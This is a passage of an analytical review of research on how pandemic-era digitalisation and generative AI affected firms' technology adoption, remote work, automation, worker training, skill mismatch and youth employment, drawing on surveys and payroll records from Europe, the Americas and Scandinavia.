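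In both countries, large firms adopted more technology. In the first German survey, 80 per cent of workplaces with at least 200 staff said that the pandemic had accelerated digitalisation, compared with 24 per cent of those with fewer than ten. The share was also among the lowest in hotels and restaurants, where many low-paid workers lost hours or jobs and digital tools could do little to make up for closed dining rooms.

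### Whether the new tools protected jobs

The two German teams disagree about the overall pace of investment, but both found that firms that bought digital tools because of the pandemic relied less on short-time work.

Gathmann and colleagues linked their survey to monthly social security records from January 2018 to December 2020 and used difference-in-differences. Before the pandemic, employment had followed similar paths at firms that later invested and firms that did not. During the pandemic, investing firms kept more of their regular employees on normal hours and retained more of their marginal workers, who earned up to €450 a month and could not receive short-time pay. The investments had no detectable effect on wages. The benefit appeared at the firms the pandemic hit hardest but not at those it hardly affected, as one would expect if the tools helped firms through the closures.

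Firms that invested also reported a greater need for training, especially in communicating and cooperating online, and most of them increased training despite the restrictions. The new technology brought their workers new skills as well as steadier jobs. It is less clear which workers gained most. In the 2023 version of the study, it was men, younger workers and the medium-skilled, while in the published version by Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues (2024), it was low- and medium-skilled workers and the young.

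Arntz and colleagues estimate that the share of employees working from home rose by 21 percentage points more at firms that invested because of the pandemic than at similar firms that did not invest. The share on short-time work was 5 to 7 percentage points lower, a large difference given an average of 11 per cent in 2021. Their estimates for total employment were positive, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

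These comparisons probably overstate the tools' effect. In a lockdown, an accountancy firm has good reason to buy laptops and has work that staff can do from home, while a hairdresser has neither. This difference hardly mattered before March 2020, so it would not show up in earlier employment trends, and controlling for permanent differences between firms would not fully correct for it. Both teams take account of industry and other characteristics, but firms in the same industry can still differ in how much of their work can be done from home.

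Gathmann and colleagues cite two studies of IT that was in place before the pandemic. Oikonomou, Pierri and Timmer (2023) found that US areas with more of it were more resilient during the pandemic, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues (2022) found the same in Germany. Firms already had this IT, so they can't have bought it because they were coping well with the pandemic. But areas with a lot of IT also tend to have a lot of office work, which may explain their resilience instead.

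A result from Arntz and colleagues supports the idea that firms reorganise when business is slow. Firms that invested in frontier technology during the pandemic, but for reasons other than the pandemic, used short-time work more than similar firms. Some may have taken the chance to install new systems while production was down and the state was paying part of the wages. Too few firms did this to make up for the investments that others cancelled.

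### Whether remote work lasted

Remote work is the clearest lasting change in how people use digital tools. When Arntz and colleagues interviewed firms, mostly in 2022, the average share of staff working from home was still 15 percentage points higher than before the pandemic. In July 2021, British firms expected that staff who could work from home would most often do so one or two days a week. Davis and colleagues (2021), cited by Conde and colleagues, predicted that remote work would settle at 30 per cent of highly skilled workers' working time, three times its earlier level.

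One reason to expect remote work to last is that firms had already made the changes needed to try it. Before 2020, an employer who wanted to try remote work had to buy equipment, change routines and risk lower output without knowing whether it would work. The lockdowns forced many employers to do all this at once. Barrero and colleagues (2021) argue that this large-scale trial made remote work last, and earlier research had found that firms that tried it tended to keep it.

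The German and British figures cover 2021 and 2022, so they show that remote work outlasted the first closures but not how common it is in 2026. Even if remote work remains common, digital investment may not keep growing, because a firm that has equipped its staff to work from home has less to buy in later years. Arntz and colleagues found that, on the whole, firms with pandemic investments did not plan to adopt more frontier technology than other firms over the next five years.

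### Whether machines replaced workers

In June 2020, the Pennsylvania Turnpike permanently laid off 500 toll collectors after switching to cashless tolls in response to COVID-19. Economists David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds called this kind of change "forced automation". This case is clear because the employer installed the technology and cut the jobs, but national employment data rarely record both.

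Ding and Saenz Molina (2020), in *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?*, looked for signs that the pandemic had sped up automation across the United States. They counted an occupation as automatable if Frey and Osborne put its probability of automation at 0.7 or higher. These occupations had 61.3 million jobs in January 2020. By April, employment had fallen by 21.9 per cent in them and by 10.6 per cent in other occupations. The gap of 11.3 percentage points had narrowed by August to 4.2 points, or about 2.6 million jobs.

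Ding and Saenz Molina tentatively conclude that the pandemic forced automation, though they acknowledge that they could not observe any job being automated. A simpler explanation, also consistent with their figures, is that automatable jobs may have suffered because fewer of them could be done from home. About 77 per cent of jobs in automatable occupations could not be done from home, compared with 50 per cent in other occupations. In August, automatable jobs were still 5.7 points behind the others among jobs that had to be done in person, but slightly ahead among those that could be done from home. If software had been replacing people, one would expect losses in automatable office work too, since much of it is already done on a computer.

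Frey and Osborne's list also includes waiters, whom few restaurants replaced with machines that summer. The gap was much smaller when Ding and Saenz Molina grouped occupations by how routine their tasks were. Their best evidence for automation comes from outside the service sector, where demand had fallen less but automatable occupations were still 5.8 points behind in August. But factory and construction workers also have to work in person, and their employers may have been slower to recall them.

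Whatever the cause, the losses differed by race and ethnicity. In August, automatable jobs were 7.0 points behind other jobs among minority workers and 1.9 points behind among non-Hispanic white workers.

Infection risk is a more specific test, because it gives employers a reason to prefer machines that an ordinary recession does not. *Infection Risk at Work, Automatability, and Employment* (Abeliansky, Prettner and Stöllinger, 2023) models a firm that uses whichever is cheaper for a task, a worker or a robot. For example, a worker who costs €20 an hour and handles ten parcels an hour costs €2.00 a parcel, while a robot that handles as many for €22 an hour costs €2.20. If illness and absence reduce the worker's average output to 8.5 parcels an hour, the worker's cost rises to €2.35 a parcel and the firm uses the robot.

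Using Austrian data for 2015 to 2021, Abeliansky and colleagues found that a high infection risk reduced employment during the pandemic in automatable occupations but not in others, as their model predicts. However, a fall in employment doesn't show whether an employer had bought a robot, lost its customers or struggled to find people willing to do the job. Research summarised by Colombia's central bank, Banco de la República (2025), fits the infection-risk explanation poorly, because it found that physical closeness between workers did not account for the drop in demand for automatable work.

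Data on what firms bought are a more direct test, and they suggest that the pandemic did not cause a wave of automation in German factories. Arntz and colleagues found that firms attributed almost no investment in advanced production technology to the pandemic. Their survey asked about production equipment only in manufacturing, so it may have missed machines such as hotel check-in kiosks. *The changing nature of work since the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Frenette, 2023) cites evidence that investment in robots accelerated in Canada.

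In the July 2021 survey, 63 per cent of British firms that had adopted digital technology reported no effect on the size of their workforce, while 16 per cent needed fewer workers and 13 per cent needed more. Nearly half had reorganised staff or moved them to new tasks. However, more than 70 per cent of the firms surveyed had used the furlough scheme, so some may not yet have known how many people they would need once it ended.

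Automation can lead to job losses even when investment is low, because employers can act on technology they already own. For example, an office might have installed invoice software in 2017 but kept its clerks because business was growing. If orders fell in 2020, it could lay off ten clerks and find that it didn't need to replace them. Investment would then fall in the same year that the clerks lost their jobs to the earlier software. This could reconcile Jaimovich and Siu's findings with the German surveys, so researchers have to check whether the lost jobs came back.

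### A temporary dip or a lasting loss

A fall in automatable employment suggests automation only if it persists after customers return. Ding and Saenz Molina repeated their analysis for the 2007–09 recession, and the results look quite different from those for the pandemic. The table shows how far employment growth in automatable occupations lagged growth in other occupations.

| Recession | Gap near the low point | Gap later |
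|---|---|---|
| 2007–09, compared with 2007 | 9.3 points (2010) | 10.0 points (2018) |
| COVID-19, compared with January 2020 | 11.3 points (April 2020) | 4.2 points (August 2020) |

The gap was still there eight years after the earlier recession, but nearly two-thirds of the 2020 gap closed in four months. The remaining 4.2 points could have been the start of a permanent loss or the result of restaurants and hotels reopening slowly, and the data end in August 2020, too early to tell which. Forsythe and colleagues, who had later data, found little lasting reallocation of US workers, which makes slow reopening the more likely explanation.

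In Colombia, employers posted fewer vacancies for automatable occupations, relative to others, for about a year and a half. The central bank's summary reports a difference of more than 0.35 percentage points in the first six months, but its graph uses logarithms, so the figure probably means a drop of about 30 per cent. The difference was no longer statistically significant by late 2021, but vacancies did not rise above normal to make up for the earlier shortfall.

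A temporary fall in vacancies can leave a lasting gap in employment. If 100 people leave an occupation every year and employers normally hire 100 replacements, a 30 per cent cut in hiring for 18 months leaves it 45 jobs smaller. Returning to 100 hires a year does not restore those jobs. The loss would be smaller if fewer people left during the crisis, as often happens when other jobs are scarce, but the Colombian researchers found similar differences in salaried employment. The effect was larger and lasted longer for workers over 40, and was more severe for women. Investment in machinery and equipment also rose sharply between 2019 and 2021, which makes automation more plausible in Colombia than in the United States, although the data do not show whether the employers who cut hiring were the ones who bought the machines.

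Conde and colleagues report that researchers in Chile also found larger job losses in the most automatable occupations, and that the losses were smaller in sectors where more people could work remotely. Their own data for Mexico, which run to mid-2022, show no such loss overall. From late 2021, employment in automatable occupations grew slightly faster than in others.

Conde and colleagues did find a difference in formal employment, which covers about half of workers in Mexico. By mid-2022, people in automatable occupations had become 2 percentage points less likely, relative to other workers, to hold a formal job. The researchers consider this consistent with formal firms adopting new technology, though they had no data on what technology firms used. But they measured the share of employed people who have formal jobs, which can fall without any loss of work. In an occupation with 100 workers,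 for example, the number with formal jobs could fall from 50 to 48 while the number with informal jobs rises from 50 to 52. Some workers may have lost their formal jobs in the lockdown and started again informally, which would make them less secure but would not be evidence of automation. The researchers also found no difference in formal employment between routine and non-routine occupations.

Canada had the clearest lasting change in the mix of jobs. Frenette found that managerial, professional and technical occupations grew from 32.3 per cent of employment in 2019 to 36.0 per cent in 2022. Nearly a third of the total increase since 1987 came in those three years. Part of the 2019 to 2022 increase came from growth in industries that employ many professionals, but 2.0 to 2.3 of the 3.7 percentage points remained after Frenette accounted for this. The only similar rise was from 1992 to 1995.

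Most of the decline was outside the routine jobs that computers had replaced in earlier decades. The share of employment in service occupations, such as waiting tables and cleaning, fell by 2.1 percentage points after three decades of moderate growth. The share in production and repair fell by 1.2 points, continuing its long decline at a modestly faster rate. The share in sales, clerical and administrative support hardly changed. If the pandemic had set off widespread office automation, clerical jobs should have been among the first to decline.

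## What workers report about tasks, training and skill mismatch

Surveys of firms can measure what digital equipment employers bought during the pandemic, but the workers who used it know more about how their work changed. *Setting Europe on course for a human digital transition* (2022) reports on the second European skills and jobs survey, in which Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, questioned 46,213 employees aged 25 to 64 in the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland between May and July 2021. Cedefop combined at least 500 phone interviews in each country with answers from online panels, and weighted the results to match each country's workforce.

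The survey left out the self-employed and anyone without a job. Cedefop describes the respondents as labour market "survivors" and warns that their answers are weak evidence on how jobs disappear. The interviews took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so they provide little evidence about generative AI.

### New tools and changed tasks

In the year before the survey, 44 per cent of employees saw their workplace introduce new digital technology, and 35 per cent had to learn a new program or computerised machine for their own job. Only about 24 per cent reported both, because nearly half of those whose workplace introduced new technology did not have to learn any. Another 11 per cent had to learn a new program or machine but reported no new technology at their workplace. Many of them were probably recent recruits, since the survey counted a program as new if the worker had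 started using it that year, however long the employer had owned it.

In a chapter of Pouliakas and Santangelo's collection, McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues used the same survey to examine what happened to these workers' tasks. They report that 42 per cent had to learn new technology. This figure matches the unweighted responses, which probably explains why it is higher than 35 per cent, since people on online panels tend to be more at ease with computers.

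| Experience in the past year | Share of respondents | Took job-related training | Difference from first group, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology to learn | 58% | 51% | – |
| New technology, same tasks | 14% | 74% | 13.6 points |
| New technology, lost tasks only | 5% | 81% | 19.7 points |
| New technology, gained tasks only | 10% | 84% | 22.8 points |
| New technology, lost and gained tasks | 13% | 88% | 25.6 points |

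An invoice clerk who used to enter data and now checks what new software enters would belong in the last row. Only about one in nine of those who learned new technology lost tasks without gaining any. The last column compares workers with similar education, jobs and digital skills. McGuinness and colleagues give the final figure as "over 26 percentage points" in their text, slightly more than in their results table.

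Part of the link between technology and training comes from how the two are measured. Someone who took a course on a new program counts as having both learned new technology and received training. New recruits add to the problem, because employers often train them whether or not the technology has changed. McGuinness and colleagues controlled for time with the employer, and they calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to be strong to explain away their results, but that calculation doesn't address the double counting.

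Among people who had all learned new technology, those who both lost and gained tasks were 12 percentage points more likely to have trained than those whose tasks stayed the same. This fits with workers needing training when their tasks change, but training could also lead employers to give workers new tasks.

Autor, Levy and Murnane's theory predicts that computers take over routine tasks first. In this survey, people in repetitive jobs were slightly less likely than others to report only losing tasks, and about equally likely to report both losing and gaining them. People who often had to respond to unpredictable situations were 7 percentage points more likely to report both. This is weak evidence against the theory, because people whose routine jobs disappeared altogether might have been out of work and so missing from the survey. Those still employed also described their jobs after the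 software arrived, and it might already have taken over the repetitive parts.

### Whether sudden digitalisation improved the match

Many European workers had jobs that did not fit their skills. Cedefop found that 28 per cent had more education than their job required and 12 per cent had less. Only 45 per cent could use their knowledge and skills to a great extent.

In another chapter of Pouliakas and Santangelo's collection, Zhu and Yang tried to determine whether sudden digitalisation during the pandemic improved or worsened this fit. They used an instrumental variable because workers who went digital already differed from those who didn't.

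The instrument is an index of how strict each country's pandemic rules were, from 0 to 100 and averaged over May to August 2021, multiplied by a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI. People in exposed occupations under strict rules therefore get high values. For example, if strictness is 60, an occupation with an exposure of 0.8 gets a value of 48, and one with an exposure of 0.2 gets 12.

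The estimate then takes two steps:

1. Predict from the instrument, and from a long list of personal and job characteristics, whether each worker reported that the pandemic had affected their work.
2. Estimate how mismatch, demand for training and job satisfaction vary with that prediction.

The table shows Zhu and Yang's estimates, with ranges that follow from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range |
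|---|---|---|
| Wants IT training | +39.7 points | 22 to 57 |
| Wants general training | +15.7 points | 2 to 30 |
| Works outside own field of training | +16.6 points | 2 to 31 |
| Underuses own skills | −17.5 points | −34 to −1 |
| Job satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 10 | −3.1 | −4.3 to −1.8 |

The two mismatch results can both be true. A clerk trained in bookkeeping who starts running the office's software may use more of her abilities, even though the work is further from what she studied. Zhu and Yang conclude that digital technology complements workers' skills instead of making them redundant, but does some harm to workers' well-being.

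### Problems with the design

The first difficulty is what "affected" means. Zhu and Yang include job loss, shorter hours, changes in remote work, greater use of digital tools and new digital skill requirements in the same variable. A waiter whose restaurant cut his shifts and an accountant who moved to video calls both count as affected. Cedefop's figures show that these experiences mostly fell on different people:

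| Occupations | Lost a job, stopped working or had hours cut | Uses digital technology for tasks more often | Works remotely more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, such as cleaning | 43% | 20% | 13% |
| Manual | 38% | 24% | 17% |
| Semi-skilled | 36% | 33% | 24% |
| Skilled | 27% | 51% | 39% |

If digitalisation were driving the results, affected workers should also report more new digital tasks. Zhu and Yang's estimate of this effect was positive but too imprecise to rule out zero.

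Another problem is that the sample includes only people who had a job in mid-2021. Suppose 20 out of 100 workers underuse their skills, and 10 of those 20 lose their jobs and don't find another. The share underusing their skills falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent (10 out of 90), although nobody's job has become a better fit. About 6 per cent of respondents had lost a job because of the pandemic and found another, but the survey missed everyone who was still looking. The agency also asked only online respondents about the pandemic, which probably explains why Zhu and Yang's main estimates cover just 30,213 people.

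The instrument is also valid only if it affects workers solely through digitalisation, which is almost certainly not the case. It measures government rules, which also closed schools and kept people away from friends and colleagues, and any of this could make someone less satisfied with a job. Zhu and Yang argue that COVID-19 as a disease has no direct effect on skill mismatch or demand for training, but this doesn't rule out direct effects of the rules. The exposure score adds to the problem because a severe outbreak would change work in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations in very different ways, even without any new software. For example, ambulance workers are among the least exposed to AI and proofreading clerks among the most.

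Even a small direct effect can produce a large error. Suppose strict rules lower satisfaction by 0.3 points through isolation and make people 10 percentage points more likely to report being affected by digitalisation. The method divides 0.3 by 0.10 and attributes a 3-point fall to digitalisation, even if digitalisation had no effect. Zhu and Yang report a fall of about this size.

Several other choices make the results harder to trust. The strictness index covers the summer of 2021, long after most offices had gone online, so a country that locked down hard in spring 2020 and then reopened counts as lenient. Zhu and Yang do not list country among their controls, so other differences between strict and lenient countries could affect the estimates. They control for remote work and digital devices, which removes some of the change they want to measure. Everyone in the same occupation and country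 has the same value of the instrument, so the sample of 30,213 people provides far fewer than 30,213 independent comparisons. Unless the standard errors allow for this, the ranges in the table are too narrow, and the one for skill underuse only just excludes zero.

### What survives

A simpler comparison gives much smaller effects. In an earlier presentation, *Accelerated Digital Transformation and Skill Mismatch*, Zhu and Yang (2024) compared affected and unaffected workers of similar age, education, income and tasks. Affected workers were 10.5 points more likely to want IT training and 5.9 points more likely to want general training. They were only 0.6 points more likely to work outside their field, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also 3.9 points less likely to report vertical mismatch, which the later chapter does not cover.

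The estimated effect on horizontal mismatch rises from 0.6 to 16.6 points between the two methods, which is a reason to suspect the instrument. Some difference is expected, because an instrument measures the effect only on people whose situation it changed. The best-supported finding is that people whose work the pandemic disrupted wanted more IT training, and an effect of about 10 points is more believable than one of 40. Even this is a correlation, since people who already wanted to learn may have taken up new tools more readily.

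Zhu and Yang's finding that skill underuse fell by 17.5 points is much less reliable. Curci, Greenan and Napolitano, also in Pouliakas and Santangelo's collection, count workers as underusing their skills if they use them to a small extent or not at all. By that definition, the average across industries is 10 per cent of white-collar workers and 17 per cent of blue-collar workers, so a fall of 17.5 points would be larger than either share. Zhu and Yang do not state their cut-off, and one that counted more workers would make the fall possible.

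Curci and colleagues also linked employers' reports of their technology before the pandemic to workers' reports of mismatch in 2021, using averages for up to 1,314 combinations of industry and country. Digital technology had no direct link with mismatch. Training, autonomy and a say in decisions mattered more, and seemed to reduce skill underuse, especially among blue-collar workers. Industry averages can hide gains for some workers and losses for others, but they provide no evidence of a large general improvement in mismatch.

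Rapid digitalisation may well have made some people unhappy at work, but a fall of 3.1 points is too large to accept on this evidence. Cedefop found that people in more digital jobs were more satisfied, though these jobs also tend to offer more autonomy. Cedefop's online summary of the 2026 collection nevertheless presents the 17.5-point fall in skill underuse as an effect of accelerated digitalisation. It also reports an increase in training, but Zhu and Yang measured demand for training.

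### Who gets digital work and training

Zhu and Yang report that the benefits of digitalisation went mainly to men, city dwellers, graduates and people in non-routine jobs. These results have the same weaknesses as their main estimates. Finding a clear effect for men and an unclear one for women also doesn't prove that the effects differ. The survey's simpler figures are better evidence of unequal access.

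Cedefop found that 52 per cent of highly educated employees saw new digital technology introduced at their workplace, compared with 33 per cent of those with little education. The difference by age was smaller, with 48 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 and 39 per cent of those aged 55 to 64 seeing new technology introduced. Among people who used a computer at work, 43 per cent of the highly educated learned new software, compared with 26 per cent of the least educated.

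Differences in the jobs people hold explain only some of these gaps. Leitner and Zilian, in Pouliakas and Santangelo's collection, compared people in the same occupation and industry. Younger workers were still more likely than older ones, and men more likely than women, to do the most demanding digital tasks, such as programming. The gender gap was, if anything, wider among the young, so it may not disappear as older workers retire.

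People in the most digital jobs had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of receiving IT training, with no significant difference by age or sex. Older workers and women got less training mainly because fewer of them had those jobs, so equal treatment within each job will not close the gap. Leitner and Zilian conclude that both groups need more training than others, but training alone may not help if employers keep giving digital tasks to younger men.

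In the year before the survey, 26 per cent of employees had digital skills training, 36 per cent had only other kinds of training and 38 per cent had no training at all, according to a chapter by Bertoni, Cosgrove and colleagues in the same collection. About 13 per cent said they needed to improve their digital skills to a great extent. Of these, 46 per cent had digital training, so about 7 per cent of all employees reported this need but had no digital training.

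People who reported large digital skill gaps were more likely than others to be young, male and highly educated. The question asked what they needed to do their own job better, so by this measure a programmer struggling with a new language has a gap, while a warehouse worker who never uses a computer has none. The warehouse worker's lack of digital skills would matter if they had to find an office job, so surveys of this kind are a poor guide to who would struggle after losing a job.

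Employers also influence who gets training. Workers whose organisation systematically reviewed training needs were 9 percentage points more likely to have had digital training than similar workers in other organisations. Bertoni and colleagues took workplace size into account, which matters because larger organisations may find such reviews easier to run.

People who have been unemployed seem to have less access to workplaces with new technology. Lima and Korkut, in Pouliakas and Santangelo's collection, compared employees who had been unemployed or otherwise out of work before their current job with those who had moved from another job. The ratio of the first group to the second was about a quarter lower at firms that had adopted new digital technology, in both routine and non-routine work. For example, if other firms had 20 employees who had been out of work for every 100 who had changed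 jobs, adopting firms would have 15.

Lima and Korkut take this as a sign that innovative firms are reluctant to hire the unemployed. Their data cannot establish that, because the survey recorded the firm's technology in 2021 but the worker's situation before joining, which for the average respondent was about ten years earlier. A firm could have hired an unemployed person in 2008 and bought its software in 2020. Their list of controls also omits education. Less educated people are more likely to become unemployed and more likely to work where there is little new technology, which could produce the same pattern even if firms were not reluctant to hire the unemployed.

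### Fear of losing work

Cedefop reports that in 2021, 38 per cent of employees thought there was some chance they would lose their job within 12 months, and that about half of them blamed digital technology. "Some chance" covers anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty, so these figures do not measure how many employees expected to lose their job.

About 35 per cent of the workers surveyed thought to a great or moderate extent that new technology could or would do part or all of their job. The question covered only what workers expected, so this figure may include some who would welcome the change, although Cedefop describes it as concern. More workers, 45 per cent, thought that new technology would require knowledge and skills they lacked.

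Workers' expectations partly reflect how much technology they already use. In the most digital jobs, 46 per cent saw some chance of losing their job, compared with 38 per cent overall. Among people who used no computer at work, only one in four thought technology could or would do some of their tasks. The rest may be right, since software can do little of a cleaner's work, but Cedefop suggests that many are unaware of the risk. Workers who use new technology aren't always alarmed by it. Serodes, in Pouliakas and Santangelo's collection, reports that 75 per cent of school teachers had to use new digital tools in the first year of the pandemic, yet a large majority expected technology to have little effect on their employment.

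Workers who expect automation also seem more likely to prepare for it. Bertoni and colleagues found that workers who thought technology could do their job were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to have had digital training than similar workers who did not. Those who strongly expected to need new skills were 10 percentage points more likely. The survey measured training and expectations at the same time, so the training could have led to the expectations, for example by showing workers what new software can do.

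Workers' newer answers about AI resemble those about earlier software. McGuinness and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of AI skills, also by the EU agency, in which about one in three European workers reported losing some tasks because of AI and four in ten reported taking on new or different ones. They do not say whether these shares cover all workers or only those who use AI. If they cover only AI users, far fewer people's work has changed.

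Asking workers whether they have lost a job because of AI is harder than asking about their tasks. A survey of employees would miss anyone still out of work. People who have lost a job may not know why, since an employer that installs new software and loses a big customer in the same month could blame either. The question would also miss graduates whom firms would have hired if not for AI, because they have no lost job to report.

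## Employment and hiring records since generative AI

Researchers compare groups of workers in payroll, tax and benefit records to find out whether firms are hiring fewer people because of AI. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports unemployment of 4.0 per cent and little or no change in employment in any major industry.

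National totals like these could change little even if firms had stopped hiring for some kinds of office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by two US research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The study puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired the missing workers. The estimated gap depends heavily on the benchmark, though, because growth only 0.7 percentage points a year slower than the old trend since 2019 would produce it. The researchers also say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

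### A 19 per cent gap among young workers

The best-known evidence on missing hires comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, the payroll company whose data Cajner and colleagues used to track job losses in 2020. They followed a fixed set of firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores.

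They find no economy-wide job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore at 89 per cent of its November 2022 level, and would be at 110 per cent if it had kept pace with the rest:

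0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

That is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent figure compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it does not mean that a fifth of them are out of work. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten of the first group enter other jobs instead, the ratio becomes 90/110, a shortfall of 18 per cent, although all 200 still have work.

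The real figures partly fit this pattern. In November 2022, 57 per cent of the age group worked in the exposed occupations, so the 11 per cent fall there reduced the group's total employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, and the total fell by only 1.9 per cent. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 40.

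Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them together with it. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. Scores for working together with Claude had no clear link with young workers' employment and a slightly positive link with employment among workers over 40. This pattern is better evidence of AI's involvement than the overall gap, because it is hard to see why interest rates would produce it. But offshoring might, since tasks that people can hand over whole to Claude may also be easy to hand over to contractors abroad.

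Base pay has hardly diverged. However, the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so they could miss some of the adjustment in pay.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Payroll records show that both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages and at all levels of AI exposure. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so departures can't explain the employment gap between the two groups. The gap opened because hiring fell further in the exposed occupations.

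A modest cut in hiring can cause a large fall in employment in a narrow age group, even if nobody loses a job. For example, a firm might have 100 employees aged 22 to 25 and recruit only at age 22. Each year, 25 of them turn 26 and leave the group but stay at the firm. If the firm hires 22 people a year instead of 25, the group shrinks to about 89 in three and a half years.

The same mechanism could provide an explanation that does not involve AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, whereas a cook or roofer may have started at 18. When all hiring slows, as it does when fewer people leave their jobs, employment among people aged 22 to 25 would therefore fall most in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger sample is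 small and volatile.

Other evidence on entry-level hiring is weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic found tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The study that Irwin and Brown describe found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. If the average share were 20 per cent, for example, it would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. However, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had declined at similar rates.

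### Danish workers who use chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly whether they use AI, which exposure scores do not record. In late 2024, they worked with Denmark's national statistics office to invite 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations to take a survey. The occupations included accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey, and the researchers linked their answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

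Chatbot use had an estimated effect close to zero on earnings and hours in a difference-in-differences comparison of users with similar non-users before and after November 2022. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The result also holds for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains, and none of the 11 occupations had a significant effect. Simply comparing the pay of users and non-users would have been misleading, because users already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Workers' own impressions agree with the records, as 98 per cent of users report no effect on their earnings, according to RFBerlin's summary of the research, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

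Chatbots changed workers' tasks more than their pay. About 8 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where their employer did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17 per cent where the employer did. Of the new AI-related tasks, 42 per cent involved producing content, 35 per cent checking AI output or compliance, and 26 per cent fitting the tools into the workplace, for example by writing rules for their use. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 per cent had extra work because of the technology, mostly from monitoring their students' use of it. About 85 per cent of users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their hours did not fall.

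Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, they worked more hours in their latest occupation than comparable non-users, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job, because more of them had changed occupation recently. The clearest increases were in IT support and clerical work, which do not require formal qualifications. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers, but too few users switched to raise the average.

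Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people do work in which they have little experience. Starting a new job could also lead people to use chatbots, since they have more questions to ask. People often change occupation for better pay, so part of the 12 points would probably have appeared without AI.

The study's most important limitation is that its records end in December 2024, before the large gains in AI ability of 2025 and 2026. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues cite evidence that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. They also note that AI systems have moved from answering single requests to working through long tasks on their own. The Danish results are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on their users' pay and hours, but weak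 evidence about the effects of current systems.

### Sweden, Finland and Norway

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly later data from Sweden, starting with 4.6 million job advertisements. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, which helps to separate the effects of the two. After the rate rise, advertisements in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12 per cent relative to other occupations. They fell by about another 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but this second fall could be due to chance. The decline looks more closely tied to ChatGPT when exposure is measured with Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

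Lodefalk and colleagues used monthly records covering all employees in Sweden to compare more and less exposed jobs at the same employer. This removes the effects of events that affect a whole firm, such as losing a big customer. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones. On the same measure, employment had fallen by 4.9 per cent among those aged 26 to 30 and risen by 1.3 per cent among those over 50. Most of the fall in the youngest group came in 2024 and 2025, and the average fall over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was only 1 per cent.

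The trends in more and less exposed jobs already differed before ChatGPT, which weakens the comparison. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs had been rising in relative terms, so Lodefalk and colleagues argue that the later fall would look larger if measured against a continuation of that trend. But the end of a hiring boom would also produce a relative rise followed by a fall. The fall's late start is a better argument for an AI effect, since a correction to pandemic hiring would probably have started before 2024. Lodefalk and colleagues could not observe which employers used AI, and they acknowledge that Swedish employment law, which favours long-serving staff in layoffs, may explain part of the age pattern.

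They also cite Kauhanen and Rouvinen, who found no such effect in Finland using the same method. In Norway, *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (2026) covers every private-sector job up to February 2026. After October 2022, employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3 per cent in the least exposed, a negligible difference. For young workers, the estimated gap is close to zero but imprecise, so a substantial effect remains possible.

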